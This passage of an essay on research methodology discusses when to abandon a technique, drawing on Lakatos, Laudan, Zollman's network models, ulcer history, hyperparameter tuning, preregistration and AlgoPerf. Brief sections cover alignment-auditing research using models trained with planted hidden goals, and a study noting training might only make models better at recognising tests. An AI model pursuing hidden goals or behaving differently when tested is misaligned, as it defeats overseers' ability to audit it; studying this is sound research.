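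The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standards never require anyone to abandon a programme, because even a degenerating one might recover and a supporter can always choose to wait. He argued that the standards would have practical force only with a time limit, and that any limit would be open to Lakatos's own complaint about hasty refutation, since the programme might have recovered a little later.

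Lakatos largely accepted this. He held that people may rationally stick to a degenerating programme as long as they admit how badly it is doing, but that journals may refuse their papers and funders may refuse them money. Feyerabend was right that no record of failures can show that waiting longer would be irrational, but Lakatos's reply still works for funders, who need only a better use for the money to justify stopping. How long they should wait therefore depends on what else the money could fund.

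Laudan came closer to a usable rule in *Progress and Its Problems* (1977). He argued that scientists should accept the research tradition that has solved the most important problems, but may pursue whichever is currently solving them fastest. A new technique can therefore be worth pursuing while it still performs worse than an old baseline, if it is catching up. By the same reasoning, a team has grounds to abandon a technique when a rival is improving faster.

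People can apply this rule without deciding whether a technique could ever work, but the result depends a lot on how they measure progress. In 2024, a team that judged SAEs by their reconstruction scores would have kept working on them, while a team that counted the practical tasks on which SAEs beat simple baselines would have had much less reason to. The speed of progress also depends on how many people are working on a technique, so a method that improves twice as fast with ten times the staff isn't obviously the better choice for the next researcher.

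If every team follows Laudan's rule with the same information, they may also all abandon a promising technique at once.

### When a whole field stops too early

Kevin Zollman, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, studied this danger in computer models published in 2007 and 2010. In the earlier model, simulated researchers choose between two methods. They know that method A succeeds 50% of the time and that method B succeeds either 50.1% or 49.9% of the time. Method B's true rate is 50.1%. In each round, every researcher picks the method they currently think is better, uses it 1,000 times, and then updates their beliefs using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.

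Only people who use B produce evidence about B. If an unlucky run persuades everyone to switch to A, that evidence stops and the mistake becomes permanent. Zollman found that this happens more often when every researcher sees everyone else's results than when each sees only those of two neighbours. The sparsely connected group learns more slowly, but it is more likely to have some members who keep using B long enough for its advantage to show.

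In Zollman's 2010 model, strong initial opinions also protect B, because a few bad results don't change researchers' minds. But a group that combines strong opinions with little communication may never agree, so Zollman concluded that diversity is valuable only for a time.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor reran the 2007 model with a wider range of values in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017), using at least 10,000 simulations for each value. They found that limiting communication helps only under a narrow range of conditions. With ten researchers, the sparse and fully connected groups differed by less than two percentage points when B succeeded 51% of the time, and did not differ when it succeeded 52.5% of the time or more. The benefit also shrank in larger groups and with more trials per round. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, the sparse group always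 reached the right answer and the fully connected group did so 99.12% of the time, but the sparse group took an average of 1,977 rounds, compared with 20 for the fully connected group.

The original values made the problem so hard because the better method, with a success rate of 50.1%, will succeed in fewer than half of 1,000 trials about 46% of the time. At 52.5%, that happens only about 5% of the time, so there are few misleading results to spread.

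Rosenstock and colleagues add that withholding data is an odd remedy for a shortage of data. They suggest having some researchers keep testing the less popular method, or requiring more evidence before anyone rejects it. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, a review of the field, accepts that the value of diversity depends critically on the difficulty of the problem. He also cites several laboratory experiments in which limiting information sometimes helped groups solve a problem.

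Safety research shares some features with the difficult cases, since few groups work on any one technique and many comparisons use only a handful of random seeds. But the models leave out systematic error, which matters most for tuning. Every simulated result is an unbiased sample of how well a method works, so enough data will always correct a mistake. If every laboratory uses the same unsuitable learning rate, more data will only make them more confident in the wrong answer. The finding that large, well-connected groups rarely go wrong is therefore little reason to expect them to avoid tuning mistakes.

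Zollman describes exploration as a kind of public good. A team that keeps testing an unpopular technique uses its own resources, while everyone benefits if the technique works, so too few teams are likely to do it. In the earlier example, a first fair test of a technique with a 50% chance of working is worth 35% of *V*. If another team is already running an equally good test, and the two tests miss independently, a second one adds only 10.5% of *V*, because it matters only when the first test misses. The last team to stop testing therefore gives up much more than a team that leaves a crowded field.

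### The bacterial theory of ulcers

Lakatos warned that scientists who eliminate a theory because of an apparent refutation may eliminate a true one. In *False Epistemologies*, Shaw connects this warning with research on peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or upper intestine. Zollman used the same case to motivate his 2010 model.

From the nineteenth century, some doctors blamed ulcers on bacteria and others on stomach acid. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria in stomach tissue from 1,180 people. For about thirty years, doctors mostly treated ulcers by reducing acid. Then Robin Warren and Barry Marshall identified *Helicobacter pylori*, a bacterium that turned out to be the main cause, and won a Nobel Prize for the discovery in 2005. In Zollman's account, Palmer's study was so convincing and so widely read that nearly everyone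 abandoned the bacterial theory, so the field went wrong even though each scientist behaved reasonably.

Palmer had used a stain that shows tissue structure well but is unsuitable for detecting these bacteria. Warren and Marshall used a silver stain, which made the bacteria visible. Palmer would probably have seen no bacteria whether or not they were there, so in Bayes' rule *m* was close to *u*, and his result should have changed few minds. The size of his study didn't help, because all 1,180 negative results had the same cause.

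In *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, Šešelja and Straßer ask whether scientists could have known this in the 1950s, and they conclude that the bacterial theory was still worth pursuing. Researchers already used silver stains to find similar bacteria. In 1940, Freedberg and Barron found spiral bacteria in ulcer patients and warned, in a paper Palmer later cited, that his kind of stain was unsuitable.

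Šešelja and Straßer use Lakatos's two heuristics to judge whether a theory deserves more work. They ask whether its supporters had a reasonable answer to the apparent refutation, and whether they had something promising to try next. The bacterial theory met both conditions, since its supporters could point to the stain as a specific possible source of error and a better stain was available. Antibiotics offered another test that didn't depend on a stain. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began treating ulcer patients with them in 1958, reportedly with great success, but he could not get his results published. Šešelja and Straßer therefore suggest that information flowed too poorly among scientists, which is the opposite of Zollman's diagnosis.

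The decisive warning is easier to pick out in hindsight, and doctors in 1954 had many other warnings to consider. But the two questions are still useful, because a team can answer them without knowing whether the theory is true.

Later evidence casts doubt on whether Palmer's study caused the theory's decline. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021), in *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, searched 162 English-language papers on the causes of ulcers from 1943 to 1953, the decade before Palmer's paper. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one discussed it in any detail. The word "acid", alone or as part of a longer word, appeared in 145. The search may have missed some work, because it left out other languages and software had indexed many of the papers. Even so, the bacterial theory seems to have had few active supporters left by the time Palmer published.

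Radomski and colleagues describe several likelier reasons for its decline. Early in the century, Edward Rosenow blamed ulcers on streptococci that spread from infected teeth and tonsils, but others could not reproduce his results. Surgeons then found that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion relieved ulcers, and many doctors came to believe that stress was a major cause. The case therefore gives little support to the idea that scientists went wrong by sharing results too freely, and Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will easily find a better example.

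Ulcer research illustrates a different mistake. Rosenow's failure counted against streptococci, one version of the bacterial theory, but interest in the whole theory faded. By Laudan's rule, most doctors were still right to work on acid, because treatments that reduced it helped their patients. But not everyone needed to, and another round of research on bacteria would have taken little effort compared with the value of a cure. Palmer already had the tissue, and treating some of it with a silver stain would have been a much fairer test.

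## What to require before declaring failure or success

Tests of a technique tend to go wrong in a few familiar ways, and each has a known remedy. The remedies come from benchmark competitions, clinical trials, psychology and conference checklists for authors. Together they form a standard that a team can apply before announcing that a technique has failed or succeeded.

| Requirement | Error it prevents |
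|---|---|
| Publish the search space and number of trials for every method | Readers mistake a difference in tuning for a difference between methods |
| Search separately for each method | A shared setting suits one method and makes another look useless |
| Let people who believe in the technique choose how to tune it | The testers leave out a hyperparameter or range that experienced users know to be important |
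| Run a case where the technique should work | The team mistakes a bug or an insensitive measurement for a failure of the technique |
| Fix the smallest effect that matters in advance | The team reads a noisy result as "no effect", or picks a threshold that suits the scores |
| Confirm the result on held-out data | The team mistakes a lucky trial for a good setting |

### Where the effort has to go

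A search gives only a lower bound on what a technique can do. If a team finds a setting where the technique scores 70, and the score replicates on held-out data with fresh seeds, the technique can reach about 70. It might reach 80 with a setting nobody tried.

To show that a technique's best achievable score is higher than the baseline's, a team needs one good setting for the technique and a serious effort to tune the baseline. Without that effort, the team has no reason to believe that the baseline couldn't score much higher than it did. To show that the technique's best achievable score is lower, the team needs one good setting for the baseline and a serious effort to tune the technique.

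Researchers often have an incentive not to test carefully. Dahl and colleagues point out that people who propose a new training algorithm have total control over the baselines, and that the least careful experiments tend to produce the most impressive results. Someone who hopes to publish a failure has a similar reason not to search too hard for a setting that works.

A claim that a defence against attackers works also requires testers to search seriously for attacks that break it, because a failed attack gives only a lower bound on what attackers can do.

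### Letting advocates do the tuning

The losing side in a comparison can nearly always find fault with the settings. The AlgoPerf benchmark addresses this by having each method's supporters choose its search space before the test. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the benchmark's first competition. Entrants could submit a search space, from which the organisers drew five settings for each task and kept the fastest. The organisers repeated this five times with new seeds and took the median. Alternatively, entrants could submit a method that needed no tuning by the user, but any time it spent trying out settings counted as training time.

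Five of the ten methods scored under the first set of rules beat the organisers' baseline, and the winner trained about 28% faster on average. Under the second set, only one of five beat it. Entrants chose to take part, so we can't use these proportions to estimate how many published methods work. But each losing method had a motivated advocate, which makes the losses harder to dismiss.

The organisers also tested the methods on held-out variants of most tasks, such as a network with a different activation function. On a task about the properties of molecules, five of the eleven methods, including the baseline, reached the target but received no credit because they were too slow on a variant.

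Where no competition exists, the two sides can design the test together. *Generative Adversarial Collaborations* (2024), a guide for organisers of such projects, describes fields in which each camp complains that the other ran the wrong experiment or left out a key control. It recommends that the camps work out exactly where they disagree and agree on a plan to resolve it. For disputes that experiments can't easily settle, *Theoretical adversarial collaboration* (2026) provides a stricter template, which allows publication only once the collaboration has met an agreed condition for progress. The dispute over steering with SAEs would suit a joint experiment. The AxBench team could tune LoRA while Jørgensen and Hansen tuned the SAEs, using concepts that both sides had accepted beforehand. The losing side might still object afterwards, but would have to explain why it hadn't raised the problem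 earlier.

### A case where the technique should work

If a technique fails where it ought to succeed, a likely cause is an error in the code or the measurement. A team can start by reproducing the inventors' own result. It should also check that the technique is switched on, as the AlgoPerf results below show.

In *Towards Easier-to-Tune Training Algorithms*, Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues (2026) ranked 13 entries that each had to use a single configuration across nine tasks. The second-place entry was based on AdEMAMix, an optimizer that adds a second, slower average of past gradients to AdamW. AdEMAMix phases in the slow average, and this entry did so over 500,000 steps, although the tasks last only about 8,000 to 113,000 steps. The slow average therefore had little effect, and the entry was in effect a well-tuned AdamW. An entry that did make real use of the slow average came 12th.

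Someone who saw only the second-place result could have credited AdEMAMix with AdamW's success. With only the 12th-place result, they could have dropped AdEMAMix altogether, even though it reached the language modelling target in 27% of the time limit, compared with 38% for the baseline.

To test whether a tool helps auditors discover a model's hidden goal, researchers must first train a model that has one. Sam Marks estimates that one such model took 8 to 12 person-months, though he thinks he could now make a similar one in 1.5 to 3. *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science* (Marks, 2025) proposes scoring auditing tools on a standard set of these models, because alignment researchers have no agreed way to tell which lines of work are producing results.

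Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that bad metrics are worse than none because they mislead people. Marks agreed in general but defended his particular metric. Ryan Greenblatt raised the narrower concern that the planted goals may differ too much from the kinds of misalignment that worry him most. If he is right, a tool that finds every planted goal might still miss a real one. But a tool that can't find even an easy planted goal has probably failed for a reason that matters in other cases too.

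### What to decide before seeing the scores

Muon came sixth in the 2026 AlgoPerf ranking. When Kasimbeg and colleagues made every target 12% easier, it came first. Either set of targets might be reasonable, but anyone who chooses between them after seeing the results can choose the winner.

The same is true of the metric. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes a study that predicted how widely posts spread on social media. A model predicted with nearly 100% accuracy whether a post would get at least ten reposts, mainly because so few posts do. On the same data, a model explained only about 35% of the variation in the number of reposts.

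One remedy is preregistration, in which researchers record their plans before they run a study. Before training, they write down the question, the data, the metric and the baselines. Before testing, they record the final settings, the computing budget, any changes of plan and whether they have already looked at the test data. Six doctoral students tried this on a prediction task, and five saw clear value in it. But when asked what they would do after a disappointing test score, half described steps that would have reused the test data.

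*Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests preregistering the tuning procedure. Researchers can't preregister the best learning rate itself, because the experiment is supposed to find it. A plan might specify 60 trials with settings drawn at random from stated ranges, five new seeds for the setting with the best validation score, and one evaluation on the test data.

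### Whether such rules change results

The clearest evidence comes from medicine. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Investigators for the 25 trials published from 2000 on had to declare that outcome in a public registry beforehand, and only 2 of those trials (8%) found a significant benefit.

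Other things changed over those decades, and some argue that there were fewer effective new drugs to test. But 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure, so nearly half could have reported a success if their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards.

The evidence from psychology is more mixed. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 152 ordinary papers with 71 Registered Reports, which journals accept or reject before anyone knows the results. The first hypothesis held up in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the Registered Reports. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker et al., 2023) left out Registered Reports and compared 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones that weren't. The preregistered studies didn't have a lower share of positive results, but they had larger samples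 and more often included a calculation of statistical power.

A journal's promise to publish whatever the results may therefore help more than preregistering a plan alone. The comparison is imperfect, because researchers may choose the Registered Report format for hypotheses they already doubt.

Machine learning offers less evidence. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI publication venues don't require preregistration and argues that they should. Some language-processing conferences have authors fill in a checklist on what they report. *Reproducibility in NLP* (2023) found that authors answered yes to 62.7% of the items, and that the conferences accepted papers with more yes answers more often. This is weak evidence that checklists help, since authors grade themselves and careful authors probably write better papers anyway.

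### A negative result with stated limits

OpenAI published a good example of a limited negative claim in March 2026. Language models are trained on many stories about AI systems turning on people, and some researchers worry that models learn to behave like the AIs in those stories. Tice and colleagues had found that training models on invented documents about misbehaving AIs made them behave worse, and that documents about well-behaved AIs might make them behave better. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* examined whether the effect would also appear in a model closer to a commercial one.

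The team started with a pretrained model the size of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models. One copy trained on 230,000 documents (about 340 million tokens) in which AIs choose the aligned action. A second trained on the same number of documents in which AIs choose the misaligned action, and a third skipped this stage, called midtraining. All three then received the same reasoning training. The team left out safety training, which could have hidden or amplified the effect.

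On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the three models came out in the expected order, though the gaps were smaller than Tice and colleagues had found. This served as a positive control, showing that the documents had changed the model and that a test could detect the change. In chat tests, the models trained on good and bad documents scored about the same in all but two cases, and in one of them the model trained on bad documents behaved better. In tests where the model acts as an agent, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

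OpenAI concluded that midtraining on these documents had not meaningfully improved its model's alignment. It left open whether other kinds of documents, more documents, or earlier training would work. It also didn't know whether such training makes models behave better or only makes them better at recognising tests. The team said it was still excited about the general approach.

The post states its scope clearly but meets only part of the standard. It reports one training run per condition and one amount of data, so the technique got hardly any tuning. It also doesn't specify the smallest effect that would matter, so readers can't tell from "not significantly different" how large a benefit the tests could have missed. There is also a hint of a benefit in the chat results, where both kinds of documents left the model at least as well aligned as no documents did, and considerably better aligned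 in two tests. Summarizing the post as "midtraining doesn't work" would leave this out.

### A model statement of abandonment

A team that gives up on a technique can state its scope, effort and remaining doubt in less than a page. Here is how an imaginary team might do it for an unlearning method:

> The team has stopped funding work on Method M for removing knowledge of dangerous chemistry from its 8-billion-parameter chat model. It has not tested larger models, other subjects or other unlearning methods, and draws no conclusion about them. The team tried 60 random settings each for Method M and the baseline. One of the method's inventors chose its search ranges, and the best settings of both methods lay well inside their ranges. The team's code also reproduced the inventors' published result on the inventors' model. Before testing, the team decided that only an improvement of at least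 5 points would justify the extra work of using Method M. With five new seeds and unseen questions, Method M scored 1 point below the baseline (90% confidence interval: 3.5 points below to 1.5 above). If at least 5% of the settings in these ranges beat the baseline by 5 points, 60 random trials would include one about 95% of the time, but the team could have missed a smaller group of good settings. It estimates about a 10% chance that Method M can beat the baseline by 5 points on this model. The team will look again if someone reports a 5-point lead over a tuned baseline on unseen questions, or gives a specific reason to expect good settings outside the ranges searched. The ranges, the code and all 120 scores are public.

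The 10% figure is a judgement, but readers who disagree can see the basis for it. The last paragraph specifies what evidence an advocate should bring, which makes it awkward for the team to ignore that evidence when it arrives.

A statement of success would have much the same form, with the roles reversed. A supporter of the baseline would choose the baseline's ranges, and the remaining doubt would be whether the baseline has a better setting that nobody found.

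### Whether anyone can afford this

Christopher Potts estimates that retraining the SAEs in Gemma Scope would cost $210,000 to $350,000 in computing. Google said the project used over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, which Potts calculates is about 175,000 hours on a single AI chip, at $1.20 to $2.00 an hour. The estimate excludes the cost of running the Gemma models to produce the activations and of storing them. Trying twenty settings for the whole suite would cost $4 million to $7 million.

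Few teams have the compute to tune a whole suite, but they don't need to. They can tune on one layer of a small model and save the full-scale run for a final check. The best settings may change with model size, as NVIDIA found with SOAP, so a team that has tuned only small models should limit its claim to small models.

A team that can run only a few trials can report how little can be concluded from them. If five randomly chosen settings all fail, the team can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 45% of settings work. That may be enough to justify moving on to something else, but it is very little evidence that the technique doesn't work.

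Shared benchmarks spread the computing burden but don't remove it. The first AlgoPerf competition needed about 49,240 hours on machines with eight graphics processors each. The winning self-tuning method finished within a third of its time allowance on every task it completed, and the organisers cut that allowance in the next version from three times the ordinary limit to one and a half times.

### Requests for one more sweep

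An advocate can always ask for another search. The work of Lourie and colleagues on the shape of the loss near the best settings gives a team one way to respond. The team can use the scores from a random search to calculate a confidence interval for the highest average score of any setting in the space. If even the top of that interval falls short of the smallest improvement that matters, another sweep of the same space is probably not worth running, though settings outside that space may still score better.

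A request to search elsewhere is worth considering if it comes with a reason. For example, Nesterov's training on the 200-layer network was unstable, which was a good reason to try capping the size of the gradient, and the cap worked. There is usually no good reason to try another fifty learning rates if the best one already lies well inside the range tested.

Once the agreed search is over, it is fair to expect the advocate to run the next one, because an advocate who is right needs to find only one good setting, while the testers can never prove that none exists. This favours advocates with plenty of computing power, so a laboratory that wants to know the answer might lend some to those without it.

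### Techniques that need heroic tuning

Another objection is that a technique that works only after a huge search is useless, so a team might as well drop it after a short one. Kasimbeg and colleagues have data on this from running 100 settings of each of four optimizers on the nine AlgoPerf tasks. Each score is the time limit divided by the time a run needed to reach the target, which was partly estimated from the training curve. A score of 2 means the run took half the limit, and a run that doesn't reach the target within twice the limit scores zero.

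| Optimizer | Settings that failed (average score of 0.2 or less) | Best single setting for all tasks | Best setting for each task |
|---|---|---|---|
| NAdamW | 70% | 0.99 | 1.51 |
| Muon | 71% | 0.93 | 1.97 |
| DiLoCo | 1% | 0.79 | 1.28 |
| AdEMAMix | 85% | 0.58 | 1.40 |

NAdamW, a close relative of AdamW, failed at 70% of its settings, yet it had the best single setting of the four optimizers. Most users never notice the failures because someone else has already found and shared good values. DiLoCo almost never failed, but it was the slowest of the four when tuned for each task. Muon was the fastest when tuned for each task but lost more than half of its speed when it used one setting for every task. These figures depend on the ranges searched, and AdEMAMix had seven hyperparameters to tune while NAdamW had three.

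A difficult search is a serious drawback mainly for users who have to repeat it, such as a company that adapts a new model every week. The difficulty can be a good reason not to deploy a technique, but it doesn't show whether the idea behind the technique works.

### What cheap research agents change

AI agents that run experiments have made small searches very cheap. When only 2% of a technique's settings work, a team needs 149 trials for a 95% chance of finding one. At the pace and price of the agents in the Anthropic study by Chen and colleagues, those trials would take about 75 hours and cost $300, plus about $150 for a graphics processor at $2 an hour. Cost is now a weak excuse for not tuning experiments of this size. Agents lower the cost of tuning far less at the scale of Gemma Scope, where most of the money goes on computing.

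AI agents could make equal effort easier to arrange. A laboratory can assign identical agents to the technique and the baseline, give them the same number of hours, and tell each to get the best score it can. The comparison may still be uneven, because the agents' training data may include more about an old baseline than about a new technique.

When trials are quick and easy to run, it is also easier to keep searching until something looks good. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested whether language models show anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and other choices, the results ranged from strong anchoring to the reverse. A researcher could have picked three models with similar results and presented them as a robustness check. Vaccaro therefore asks researchers to disclose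 their pilot tests as well as their decision rule. Disclosing pilot tests is easier with agents than with people, because software can log every trial automatically. A laboratory can also deny the agents access to the test data and score one final entry from each.

### Publishing failures

None of this helps other researchers if the failures stay unpublished. *Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning* (Karl, Kemeter and colleagues, 2024) argues that conferences reward new methods mainly for beating the best existing score, so researchers drop methods that fall short and don't report them. Others then spend time and computing power on the same idea. Karl and colleagues admit that their own papers have been rejected for uncompetitive results.

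Reports of failure can lead to progress. A 1994 paper showed that recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step, have trouble learning connections between distant steps. Three years later, other researchers published the LSTM, a design meant to fix this. But the 1994 paper explained why a popular method failed. The harder case is a new method that doesn't beat the old ones, and papers reporting that result rarely get published.

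Critics worry that publishing more negative results would lower the quality of research. They also say that knowing a method failed in one setting is worth little, since the hyperparameters or the code may have been at fault. Karl and colleagues reply that a positive result can also come from a lucky setting or a well-chosen dataset, and that reviewers should demand careful experiments whether the result is positive or negative.

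A confirmed positive result gives readers a setting they can use, even if the method works nowhere else. A failed run gives them no such setting, and it can do harm if they conclude that the whole idea doesn't work and stop looking. A published failure is therefore much more useful when it includes the search space and budget, so that the next team can search somewhere else.

Karl and colleagues suggest that reviewers first judge the idea and the experimental plan without seeing the results, as in the Registered Reports that produced many more negative findings in psychology. They would also like authors to explain why a method failed, or at least to offer an intuition and some questions for others to pursue. The weaker requirement is the sensible one. Google DeepMind's team could not say why its SAE probes did worse than linear ones, but it listed the likely explanations, and its result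 was still among the most useful published about SAEs.
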